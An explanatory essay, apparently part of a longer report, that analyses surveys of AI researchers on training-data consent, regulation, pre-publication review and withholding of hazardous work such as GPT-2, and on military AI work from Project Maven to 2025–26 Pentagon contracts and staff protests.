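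Opt-out and permission rules differ in what happens when a creator does nothing. If 100 photographers display their work online and only 10 know how to object and bother to do so, an opt-out rule lets a company train on the work of the other 90 without contacting them. A permission rule bars the company from using anyone's work until that person has said yes. Opt-out rules are cheaper for companies and work well for creators with lawyers, such as large publishers. Permission rules protect creators who don't know the rule exists, but they could make it impractical to train on the work of millions of small creators whom nobody can trace.

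O'Donovan and colleagues find a large majority for constraints on companies by combining respondents who would require creators' explicit permission for training with those who would let creators opt out. Respondents were more evenly divided on whether training should be allowed when a creator has not objected. Explicit permission had the support of 47% of respondents in academic jobs and 43% of those in industry, so its overall share must have been around 45%. That leaves between a fifth and a quarter of respondents for the opt-out. Together with the quarter who wanted no restriction, between 45% and 50% would allow training when the creator has not objected.

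| How the answers are grouped | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Some restriction (permission or opt-out) | More than 65% |
| No restriction | About 25% |
| Use forbidden until the creator agrees (permission) | About 45% |
| Use allowed unless the creator objects (opt-out or no restriction) | About 45–50% |

Researchers reject unlimited training on public data by more than two to one, but they are about evenly divided over whether companies should have to ask permission first. Campaigners for artists and technology companies can therefore both cite these answers accurately, depending on how they group them.

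O'Donovan and colleagues found only a small, non-significant gap between academia and industry, which is perhaps the most informative part of the result. A permission rule would burden companies, so if respondents had simply been defending their employers, far fewer than 43% of those in industry would have chosen it. The rule would have had little effect on academics, since the question was about what companies may do. They might have answered differently if it had applied to university laboratories, which also train models on text and images from the web.

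In Pew's survey, 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, 38% were comfortable with the control they had and 4% were unsure. A right to opt out would be one way to provide that control, and an expert in government told Pew they wanted companies to let people opt out or correct how a product represents them. But the survey question didn't mention such a right, so the 57% may not all want one. For example, someone might want more control over the software their employer uses to assess them but have no opinion about which companies train AI on their photographs.

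### Testing, licensing, audits and incident reports

Current arguments about advanced AI often concern mandatory testing, licensing, audits and incident reporting, but neither Pew's expert survey nor the one by Michael and colleagues included a question about any of these. Mandatory testing would require developers to look for dangerous abilities or faults before releasing a system. Licensing would require them to get official permission to train or sell a system. In an audit, outsiders check whether a company does what it claims to do. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong.

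To run a licensing scheme well, officials have to judge in advance whether a system is safe enough, which takes expertise that many experts doubt officials have. Incident reporting initially requires only a form, a deadline and someone to read the reports. A researcher who thinks officials mean well but lack expertise therefore has a good reason to favour reporting over licensing, and the general questions about "regulation" cannot detect that preference.

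The rules also affect different people. A licence for large training runs might affect only a handful of companies, while a testing requirement for every released model, however small, would also affect graduate students. Researchers' support could depend heavily on the threshold a law set. A survey that asked about "mandatory testing" without giving a threshold would therefore have the same problem as the NLP statement, because each respondent would have to imagine the scope.

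Surveys of the public cannot show what researchers think about specific rules. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten Australians said that mandatory testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust. Researchers know more about what a test can detect, which could make them either keener on testing or more doubtful about it. People who say a safeguard would increase their trust also would not necessarily vote for the law that creates it.

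The UCL survey's closest statement to the design of regulation was that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Almost all respondents agreed, women more strongly than men. The statement was easy to agree with because it required no one to give anything up and did not specify what regulators should do after considering these effects. Still, the result suggests that very few respondents object to having regulators at all.

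### Wanting regulation and opposing a bill

Ines, an imaginary university researcher, works on software that summarises patients' records for doctors. She has seen such programs leave out a drug allergy. She thinks no hospital should be able to buy one until an independent laboratory has tested it, but she expects the government won't require this.

A bill then comes before the legislature that would create a new agency and require anyone who trains a language model, including a student with a small model on a single computer, to get a licence first. It contains nothing about hospitals. Ines has watched the politicians who drafted it struggle to explain what a language model is, and she opposes the bill.

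| What somebody asks Ines | Her answer | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to manage errors in medical AI? | 3 out of 3 | Evidence that the errors are rare and harmless |
| Should governments regulate both the development and the deployment of NLP systems? | Weakly disagree | Separate questions about development and deployment |
| Will the government go too far or not far enough? | Not far enough | A new law on testing for hospitals |
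| How much confidence does she have in the government to regulate AI effectively? | Not too much | An agency that employs people with technical training |
| Should creators be responsible for the impacts of their systems? | Agree | A version that made individual students liable |
| Does she support this bill? | No | An amendment that exempts small models and adds tests for hospitals |

Ines's answers in this table don't contradict each other. They differ because they depend on different facts, so one answer could change without affecting the others. If the agency hired fifty engineers, she might have more confidence in it, but she would still oppose a bill that made her students apply for licences. If legislators exempted small models and added the hospital tests, she might support the bill but still doubt that the agency could enforce it.

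Both sides of the debate over the bill could also easily quote her selectively. Supporters could count her among the experts who fear too little regulation, and opponents could count her among those who lack confidence in the government. Both would be accurate, but neither answer shows how she would vote.

Ines's call for more regulation by an agency she considers incompetent is hard to defend only if she wants more rules regardless of their kind. A critic might object that more rules from such an agency would mean more bad rules. This objection has force against licensing, where everything depends on the agency's judgment, but much less against liability, which courts would apply, or a requirement for independent laboratories to test medical software. Ines can respond to her distrust by choosing rules that leave less to officials' discretion.

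At least 9% of the experts Pew surveyed both feared too little regulation of AI and lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, since the two shares (56% and 53%) add up to 109%. One university expert whom Pew interviewed had watched congressional hearings on AI and concluded that the politicians "don't understand it at all". This expert doubted that Congress could bring in enough specialists to regulate AI, but still considered it very important that somebody regulate it.

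## Reviewing research before publication and withholding hazardous work

Researchers can restrict hazardous work without waiting for legislators. A university can ask its staff to discuss a paper's dangers before they post it, and a company can describe a system without letting anyone download it. When the GovAI team asked researchers about these practices in autumn 2019, the field was arguing about one particular case.

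That February, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write long passages of coherent prose. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because it was concerned about malicious uses. In May it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions while outside researchers studied the risks. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data), in November, a few weeks after the GovAI survey closed.

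### What researchers agreed to

Zhang and colleagues define pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of having "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. They asked whether machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise it when work has some chance of doing harm. Of the respondents, 20% agreed strongly and 39% agreed somewhat.

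An institution can meet this definition without ever withholding research. It has to hold a serious discussion, but the definition doesn't specify who takes part or whether anyone can block publication. Several other practices are easy to confuse with this kind of review.

| Practice | Who acts | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | The authors' institution | A serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, before release |
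| Peer review | Referees for a conference or journal | A judgment on whether the work is sound and interesting enough to publish |
| Impact statement | The authors | A passage in the paper on its possible effects on society |
| Staged release | The developer | Smaller or weaker versions first, larger ones later |
| Withholding weights | The developer | Keeping a trained model's parameters private, perhaps while selling access to the model |
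| Legal ban | The state | Penalties for publishing certain work |

The 59% who agreed were supporting a discussion, which does not show that researchers would accept bans on publication. A researcher could want every laboratory to hold such discussions and still strongly oppose a law that made publishing a paper a crime. Similarly, a researcher who finds impact statements useless could still think OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back.

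The question's wording was also rather favourable to review. The definition described a serious discussion, which is hard to object to, and did not mention delays, paperwork or the chance that a manager would use the review to suppress an embarrassing result. About two thirds of those who agreed did so only "somewhat" (39 / 59 = 66%), and some of them might have answered differently if the question had described a committee with a veto.

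Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. By that definition, 15% of respondents were very familiar with it, meaning they had worked on it, and 3% had never heard of it. Learning how systems fail may make people more cautious about publishing, or cautious people may be more likely to take up safety research. If the first explanation is right, support should have grown since 2019 as safety research has become more common, but one survey is not enough to determine which is right.

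### Which parts of a project to share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was to share seven parts of a research project, including the results, the code, the training data and the trained model. Each respondent saw three of the seven, picked at random, and chose from six answers ranging from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, compared with 22% for the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. They generally wanted the field to encourage sharing code, data and models but not require it.

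About 225 people rated each part (524 × 3/7), so the sampling error on either percentage is around five points, far smaller than the 62-point gap.

These answers are mostly compatible with support for review. Suppose a team trains a model that reads people's public posts and writes fraudulent emails tailored to them. After a long discussion, the team publishes its method and a test of how many people the emails fooled. It lends a copy of the trained model to two universities that work on spam filters, but otherwise keeps the model private. The team has reviewed its work before publication and still shared what most respondents thought researchers must share.

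At least about 43% of respondents (84 + 59 − 100) must have both supported review and thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time. These views don't fit together perfectly, because "every time" rules out a review that stops publication entirely. Perhaps these respondents thought of review as a way to decide what to leave out of a paper. Or they may have pictured ordinary research when answering about sharing and risky research when answering about review. Either way, few of them seem to have wanted to keep whole ideas secret.

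The 22% figure also does not imply that the other 78% considered trained models dangerous. A hospital's model may reveal details of the patients whose records it was trained on, and a company may regard its model as property. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry in the answers on sharing, which is some evidence that researchers were not protecting their employers' products. But each item received so few ratings that only a large difference would have been detectable.

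Five years later, most respondents to the UCL survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues left the term undefined because people in the field disagree about its meaning. For ordinary software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Some people call an AI model open source if they can download its weights (its trained parameters). Others also require the training code and the data, or at least a detailed description of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, did not publish one for AI until October 2024, three months after the UCL survey closed.

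The 22% in the 2019 GovAI survey counts only people who would require sharing trained models without exception, while the majority in the 2024 UCL survey includes anyone who broadly liked the idea. Many GovAI respondents who wanted to encourage sharing would presumably have agreed with the UCL statement too, so the two figures don't show that researchers became much keener on releasing models.

The UCL respondents may not have been thinking about hazards. Most worked in universities, and open models let academics examine systems they could never afford to train. But openness does not seem to have been a pressing concern for many of them, since only 0.6% of answers to the question on their greatest worry were about a lack of transparency in how companies develop and use models.

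Unlike most other forms of openness, releasing a model's weights is something the developer cannot reverse. Once people have copies, they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. Someone who favours both open models and pre-publication review has to decide how dangerous a model must be before the developer should withhold it, and neither survey included a question about that threshold.

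### The argument for withholding

Anyone who wants to justify withholding a piece of research has to show that publishing it would make harm easier, not just that someone could do harm with it. Critics object that most papers describe small improvements that a criminal could not use, and that anyone skilled enough to use them could probably have worked them out independently.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI found no malicious uses of the GPT-2 versions it released before the full one. This seems to support the critics, but investigators could easily have missed some misuse. They had searched for only a few months, and the same article reports that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. The critics' objection is convincing for high-level descriptions of methods, but less so for trained models and working code, which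 reduce the money and skill needed for misuse.

Withholding work also makes sense only if publication would help misusers more than the people trying to stop them. OpenAI defended its release of the full GPT-2 by saying it expected the code and weights to help researchers build detectors for machine-written text. Others compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made pictures easy to fake without ruining public life. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Those are good reasons to worry about GPT-2, but they don't show that withholding it would leave the public better prepared.

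Whether to withhold a hazardous finding depends largely on whether defenders have a remedy and how quickly they can apply it. A company may be able to fix a flaw in its software within days, so telling the company before the public has little downside. Security researchers have long done this under the name of responsible disclosure. Encryption is a harder case because replacing it across thousands of networks takes years.

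In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that AI companies had told US agencies about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the private disclosure gave the operators of the most sensitive government networks a head start in moving to newer methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged them to speed up that move.

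A head start does not protect data that has already been stolen. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later. If a new discovery could unlock that data, keeping the method secret would be the only protection left, and only until someone else found it.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, give reasons to doubt that reviewers can recognise hazardous work. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, have a fairly narrow job, yet their verdicts vary widely. Prunkl and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a British funder asked applicants for nanoscience funding to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Very few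 addressed environmental effects, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later admitted to feeling "out of their depth".

The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, so some of the problem may be fixable. Reviewers might also catch the clearest cases even if they judge the rest poorly. Their mistakes matter more if they can forbid publication. A false alarm could then waste two years of a doctoral student's work, whereas one from a panel that can only give advice takes up an afternoon of the authors' time. Doubts about reviewers' judgment are therefore a much stronger objection to a ban than to the kind of review that Zhang and colleagues asked about.

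Even a correct decision to withhold work achieves little if others publish the same thing. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model. By the time OpenAI released the full model, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI continued its staged release anyway, partly to give the field a complete example of one.

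If six groups can build the same system and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all six withhold it is 0.8⁶, or only about 26%. One group's restraint will therefore usually delay a release without preventing it.

The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Groups also influence one another's decisions. Some of those that replicated GPT-2 also chose a staged release, possibly because OpenAI had set the example. But OpenAI had also published an account of how it built the model. Withholding a model but publishing the method mainly slows down people with little money or expertise, while a well-funded group can catch up in months.

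Withholding therefore makes most sense for discoveries that few others could reproduce soon and that defenders can act on in the meantime. GPT-2 did not fit that description well, but the encryption findings may fit it better. Pre-publication review is much easier to justify, since an hour's discussion among several people is worthwhile if it occasionally changes what they publish.

### Ethics review at conferences

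In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring impact statements that covered both good and bad consequences, although authors working on very theoretical topics could write that the requirement did not apply. Referees could flag papers for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in subjects such as AI policy and fairness.

Thirteen papers reached that stage. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as discussing risks more fully or removing a problematic dataset. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes the organisers' account and objects that outsiders could not see what criteria they had used. The post accepts that a breach of professional ethics or a biased dataset might justify rejection, but warns that reviewers could also reject a paper because they dislike its findings or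 research question.

Committees sometimes look for a compromise when a field has not settled its norms. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 case from SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. Researchers studying internet censorship had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites they could reach. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top that flagged the ethical controversy.

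Prunkl and colleagues point out that conference review also comes too late to change how research is carried out, because authors have finished the work by the time they submit it. The paper may already be public, since NeurIPS lets authors post preprints. Rejecting it then denies the authors a prestigious platform but doesn't keep the information from anyone. A discussion within the authors' own institution can keep the information private if it happens before they post the paper.

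Ethical rejections have remained rare. NeurIPS reported one in 2021. In 2022 referees flagged 474 papers, and NeurIPS counted 31 submissions with confirmed ethical issues. The ethics chairs considered four of the 31 severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, about one in every 2,700 submissions that year. NeurIPS reported that referees flagged 502 papers in 2023, or 3.77% of the total, down from 4.37% in 2022.

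Many of the problems in 2022 concerned datasets, such as whether people had consented to the use of their data or whether researchers had scraped it from the web. These problems matter, but they are mostly faults in how researchers did the work. A paper on designing more effective computer viruses could use properly collected data and still be dangerous to publish. The small number of severe cases is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous research the conference receives.

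By 2026 the organisers had dropped the compulsory impact section. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors instead requires a checklist that covers societal impact alongside matters such as reproducibility. Authors should still consider possible harms but can decide where in the paper to discuss them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that these reviewers advise the main programme committee, which alone accepts or rejects papers. The committee may reject a submission that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

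The code partly resolves the complaint about hidden criteria, because anyone can now read the rules. It is harder to see how reviewers apply them. Authors may publish their ethics review if the conference accepts their paper, but not if it rejects the paper, which is when outsiders would most want to know the reasons.

The handbook combines openness and caution, much as the GovAI answers do. In it, the conference asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and to make outside scrutiny possible when they release code or models. It also asks them to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, and to follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. An author whose model is both important to check and easy to misuse would have to weigh these requests against each other. A few rules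 are firmer, such as the one against accepting research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

Other venues rely more openly on existing norms. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, for language technology research, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This gives reviewers a practical test, but the test works badly if the norms are too lax. If every group in a field routinely released hazardous models, one more release would not count as a substantial issue.

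### Safety and trade secrets

Companies have more to gain from secrecy than universities do, and their stated reasons often mix safety with competition. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both as reasons for leaving out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

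A company that keeps a model's weights private and sells access to it can both block dangerous requests and charge for every use, so withholding the weights does not reveal its motive. The kind of information withheld is a better guide. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would be useful to a rival laboratory but almost useless to a fraudster, so competition is the more plausible reason for hiding the number. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are more useful to a fraudster, which makes safety a more plausible reason for withholding them.

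Whom a company tells about its withheld work can also help show whether the motive was safety. In the encryption case, the companies warned government agencies while the discoveries remained undisclosed to the public, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). A company with purely commercial motives would have had less reason to contact the agencies, although it might still have hoped to earn goodwill or avoid blame. Another sign is whether the company has said what would make it lift the restriction. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2, after testing whether somebody could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. It kept its most capable models closed, and it is much harder to tell how far safety was the reason for that.

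O'Donovan and colleagues expect company interests to encourage more secrecy as industry comes to dominate AI research. The GovAI definition of review offers little protection against this. A company could seriously discuss a paper's dangers, then withhold it because rivals would learn too much from it. That would still count as pre-publication review, but many of the 59% who supported the idea in 2019 would probably object to the result.

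## Attitudes toward military and intelligence work

"Military AI" covers such a wide range of work that it is hard to support or oppose as a whole. An army might use machine learning to choose whom to kill, to sift intercepted messages, or to predict when a truck will need new brakes. It might also fund university research on the mathematics of learning that has no planned use. Some researchers object to particular applications, while others would rather not supply the armed forces with anything, even payroll software. Researchers who refuse to do a kind of work themselves may also have no objection to colleagues who do it.

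### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

In the GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three applications: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and military logistics software. Respondents answered on a scale from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Application | Mean | Strongly opposed | Approximate mean of everyone else |
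|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | -1.3 | 58% | -0.3 |
| Surveillance | -0.3 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 0.7 |

The last column excludes the strong opponents, who each scored -2. For logistics, the calculation is (0.5 + 0.06 × 2) / 0.94 ≈ 0.7, so the other 94% leaned moderately towards support on average.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons and another 16% opposed it less strongly, for a total of 74%. These opponents account for about all of the mean score (0.58 × -2 + 0.16 × -1 = -1.32), so supporters must have been rare.

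The surveillance result is harder to interpret because respondents had to imagine who was under surveillance. One may have pictured satellites counting another country's missile silos, while another may have pictured a government reading its own citizens' messages. Many people would accept the first and reject the second, so a mean near zero could reflect a mix of the two interpretations.

If the people who rated each application were alike, at least 52% of researchers strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons without strongly opposing work on logistics, since 58% strongly opposed the former and 6% the latter. An army that moves ammunition faster can kill more people, so a strict pacifist would strongly oppose both. Most strong opponents of autonomous weapons work therefore objected to something more specific than helping an army fight.

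Researchers might object to autonomous weapons because they kill people directly, or because no person approves each attack. A survey by RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the military, helps somewhat to separate these explanations. RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers drawn from Silicon Valley companies, defense contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. According to CSET, which compared this survey with its own, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a person also caused significant concern, so human approval did not remove the objection.

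The same engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with a group of uses that included battlefield supply chains and the forcible interception of unmanned weapons. Nearly 90% thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. They seem to have objected most to machines that targeted people, especially without supervision. However, RAND's response rate was only 1.1%, and its respondents were American engineers, many of whom had probably never published AI research. Their reasons may differ from those of the GovAI respondents.

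### Who would resign

In the GovAI survey, 225 of the 306 people who rated autonomous weapons were opposed to work on them. About 95 of these opponents (42% of opponents and 31% of all 306) said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work.

The 42% is the better measure of how strongly opponents feel. The 31% is the better starting point for an employer estimating how much of its research staff might cause trouble over a weapons project. That figure could be too low because it assumes that all 81 people who did not oppose other researchers' work would have stayed. Some of them might have tolerated colleagues building weapons but refused to work for an organisation that did so. It could also be too high, because the option combined resigning with threatening to resign, and someone who threatens to resign usually hopes to stay.

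CSET says that RAND's questions about comfort measure attitudes, while its own questions about willingness to work on a project measure behaviour. Questions about respondents' own work do come closer to measuring behaviour, but the answers are still stated intentions, since nobody had to accept or turn down a contract.

### What AI professionals would work on

Aiken and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what people would do themselves, though more of it comes from engineers than from published researchers. Of their 160 respondents, 62% worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and 60% listed engineering as a main activity. Just over half of those asked had worked for an employer with Department of Defense contracts.

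Only 4% of the people invited responded to the survey, and those hostile to the military may have ignored the invitation. To check, the team removed references to defense and national security from some pilot invitations and found no discernible change in the response rate. The check was weak because each pilot went to 300 people and only about 9 to 18 of them (3% to 6%) replied.

When Aiken and colleagues asked generally about AI projects funded by the department, 38% of respondents felt positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative, according to CSET.

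In the survey's experiment, 118 respondents each read about one hypothetical contract that their company was considering bidding for. The contract was for a humanitarian, battlefield or back-office project. The humanitarian project would use machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief. The battlefield project would make soldiers more effective by giving them augmented reality headsets, which lay digital information over what the wearer sees. These two projects each had an American and a global version, and the back-office project had only one, for a total of five versions.

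In the American versions, 86% of respondents were willing to work on weather prediction and 42% on the headsets. Willingness to work on the global weather project was 81%. Only 19 people read about the American headset project, so each answer counted for about 5 percentage points of its result. The 44-point gap between the two American projects has a margin of error of roughly 27 points either way. The kind of project clearly affected willingness, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

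These answers also give a rough estimate of how many people rejected the military as a customer, since anyone who did should have turned down weather prediction too. Only about 8 of the 47 people who read about that project (17%) were unwilling to work on it, and some of them may have just found the subject uninteresting. Outright rejection of the department was therefore uncommon in this sample, although most respondents did not want to work on everything it might pay for.

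Across all five versions, 64% were willing. This implies a rate of about 55% among the 52 people who read about either the back-office project or the global headset project. Aiken and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to do back-office work than humanitarian work, which is hard to explain by fear of causing harm alone. Respondents may have thought that better administration would help the department fight, but they may also have expected the job to be boring.

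Whether a project served the United States or the world made no significant difference. This is surprising, because respondents chose "global benefit" more than any other factor that would make them more willing to work on a defense contract. Aiken and colleagues suspect the discrepancy comes from the wording of that option, which gave humanitarian relief as its example, so respondents may have been drawn to the relief rather than the global reach.

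The team also asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all versions, 36% would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The least common choices were resigning or threatening to resign, and protesting or speaking out publicly. This is compatible with the 42% in the GovAI survey, because that figure came only from people who opposed autonomous weapons and had to imagine their own organisation building them, while most people in the CSET experiment read about weather forecasts, office software or headsets.

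Among those who read about the headsets, the most common response was to avoid the project. Avoidance attracts no press coverage, and an engineer at a large company can often avoid a project by asking to change teams. Public letters and resignations therefore understate how many people refuse military work.

### Reasons for and against

Aiken and colleagues asked respondents to write down the most convincing reason to work on a defense project. About 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. When given a list and asked which benefits were personally compelling, respondents most often chose interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. Fewer than half chose civic duty. The two questions differ because an engineer may think protecting the country is the best argument for taking a defense contract but be more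 tempted by an unusual dataset.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents said the risk of doing harm was the most convincing reason to refuse defense work. One called much of the department's work "basically pointless murder". The next most common reasons were practical, such as limits on publishing and bureaucratic requirements. When choosing from a list, people who already viewed defense work negatively overwhelmingly picked discomfort with how the department might use the results. Those who viewed it positively were more concerned about poorly resourced projects and security clearances.

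An argument that persuades one group may therefore have little effect on the other. Of those who felt positive, 40% said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. In the negative group, 45% said the same of a project without combat uses, compared with 25% of the positive group. Officials who want to recruit sceptics would probably have more success offering non-combat work than warning about China or Russia.

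Published principles had less effect. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey, and 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After the team gave them a link to the principles, more than half said their willingness had not changed, and almost all the others said they had become more willing. Just over 40% said a stronger commitment to safety and security, or to limiting privacy and bias risks, would make them more willing, so respondents may have thought the principles were too weak a commitment, or doubted that the department would follow them.

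People who had worked on defense projects were more positive about them. Experience may have reassured them, but people with objections would also have been less likely to take those jobs. Respondents could refuse such work only if they knew its purpose or funder, and just 17% said they always knew who funded their projects.

### Basic research and public funding

Basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product, attracts less opposition than applied research. A majority of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to work on a defense contract if it funded only basic research. In a pilot with 42 people, Aiken and colleagues also found that respondents felt more positive about accepting defense grants for basic research than for applied research. One respondent pointed out that the internet and GPS came from research funded by the Defense Department.

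A researcher who takes a military grant for basic research may be closer to the battlefield than the word "basic" implies. Suppose a defense agency pays a university to study how a program can recognise objects from very few examples. The professor may be thinking of rare diseases, while the agency is thinking of enemy vehicles it has seldom photographed. The agency can use the method even if the professor publishes it openly and never meets an officer. Whether this matters morally depends largely on what would have happened without the grant. If a civilian funder would have paid for the same work, refusing the military's money has little effect on what the military can eventually do. But if nobody else was interested in the problem, the grant has probably advanced the military's plans.

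In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 92 countries how government funding for AI should change in different areas. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This ranking is not evidence that most researchers want to abolish military programmes, because someone who thinks the armed forces already have enough money could want their funding to stay level and still approve of everything they do with it. Respondents in different countries were also thinking of very different governments and armies.

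Military AI hardly appears among the greatest worries that respondents reported to O'Donovan and colleagues. The published categories don't include weapons or war, and geopolitics accounts for 0.2% of answers. The categories may understate this concern, though. The team defined malicious use as harm by members of the public or criminals, but its example answer for that category also mentions armed forces. Even so, many researchers apparently object strongly to autonomous weapons without ranking them first among AI's dangers.

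### Project Maven

In 2017 Google took an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis project. In April 2018 The New York Times published a protest letter in which more than 3,100 employees said Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees later signed it, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen had resigned. In early June Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

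Fewer than 5% of employees signed the letter, and the number who resigned was about 0.3% of the number who signed. If the 4,000 signatories had resigned or threatened to at the 42% rate reported by the GovAI opponents, there would have been nearly 1,700 resignations or threats. The comparison is unfair because Maven differed from an autonomous weapon and nobody counted private threats. Google also gave way about two months after the letter became public, which removed the main reason to leave. The GovAI respondents may have meant what they said, since an employer that takes their objections seriously can back down before many people resign.

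In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of respondents sided with the Google protesters, 38% strongly and 21% less strongly. Some probably objected to helping the military analyse drone footage, while others may have felt that a company should listen to its staff. Sympathy with the protest extended well beyond the people who took part, but most respondents risked nothing by expressing it, because they did not work for Google and the dispute was over.

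A protest at Microsoft achieved less. Aiken and colleagues recount that in 2018 some employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft refused and won the contract in October 2019. JEDI involved general computing services, so it may have been harder to unite staff against than a project to find objects in drone footage.

Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, so critics of the protest can argue that it only changed who did the work. This is a serious objection to refusing a contract in order to prevent harm, at least when competitors are equally capable and eager. It is a much weaker objection to people who refuse because they do not want to take part in killing, even if others will.

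### Contracts and protests in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since loosened their policies on military work. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In February 2025 Google deleted from its AI principles a June 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms.

In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for records of the four companies' military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship documented in those records as intimate.

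After that, the main dispute was over which uses a company should permit. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic was willing to serve the military but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic's position resembled the average answers in the GovAI survey, where respondents leaned against surveillance, strongly opposed autonomous weapons and mildly supported logistics. The surveillance answers are less comparable because the GovAI question was not limited to watching a country's own citizens.

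Developers also limit how models can be used by training them to decline some requests. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". There are innocent reasons to want this, such as helping a supply officer who asks how to store explosives safely. But if the model rarely refuses, limits on its use depend almost entirely on the contract and on the people who enforce it.

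Staff have protested military work several times, though the number who took part is only partly known. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff according to Time magazine, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that around 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to unionise, partly over defense work, and that at least five people had resigned. During the Anthropic dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to hold to the same two limits.

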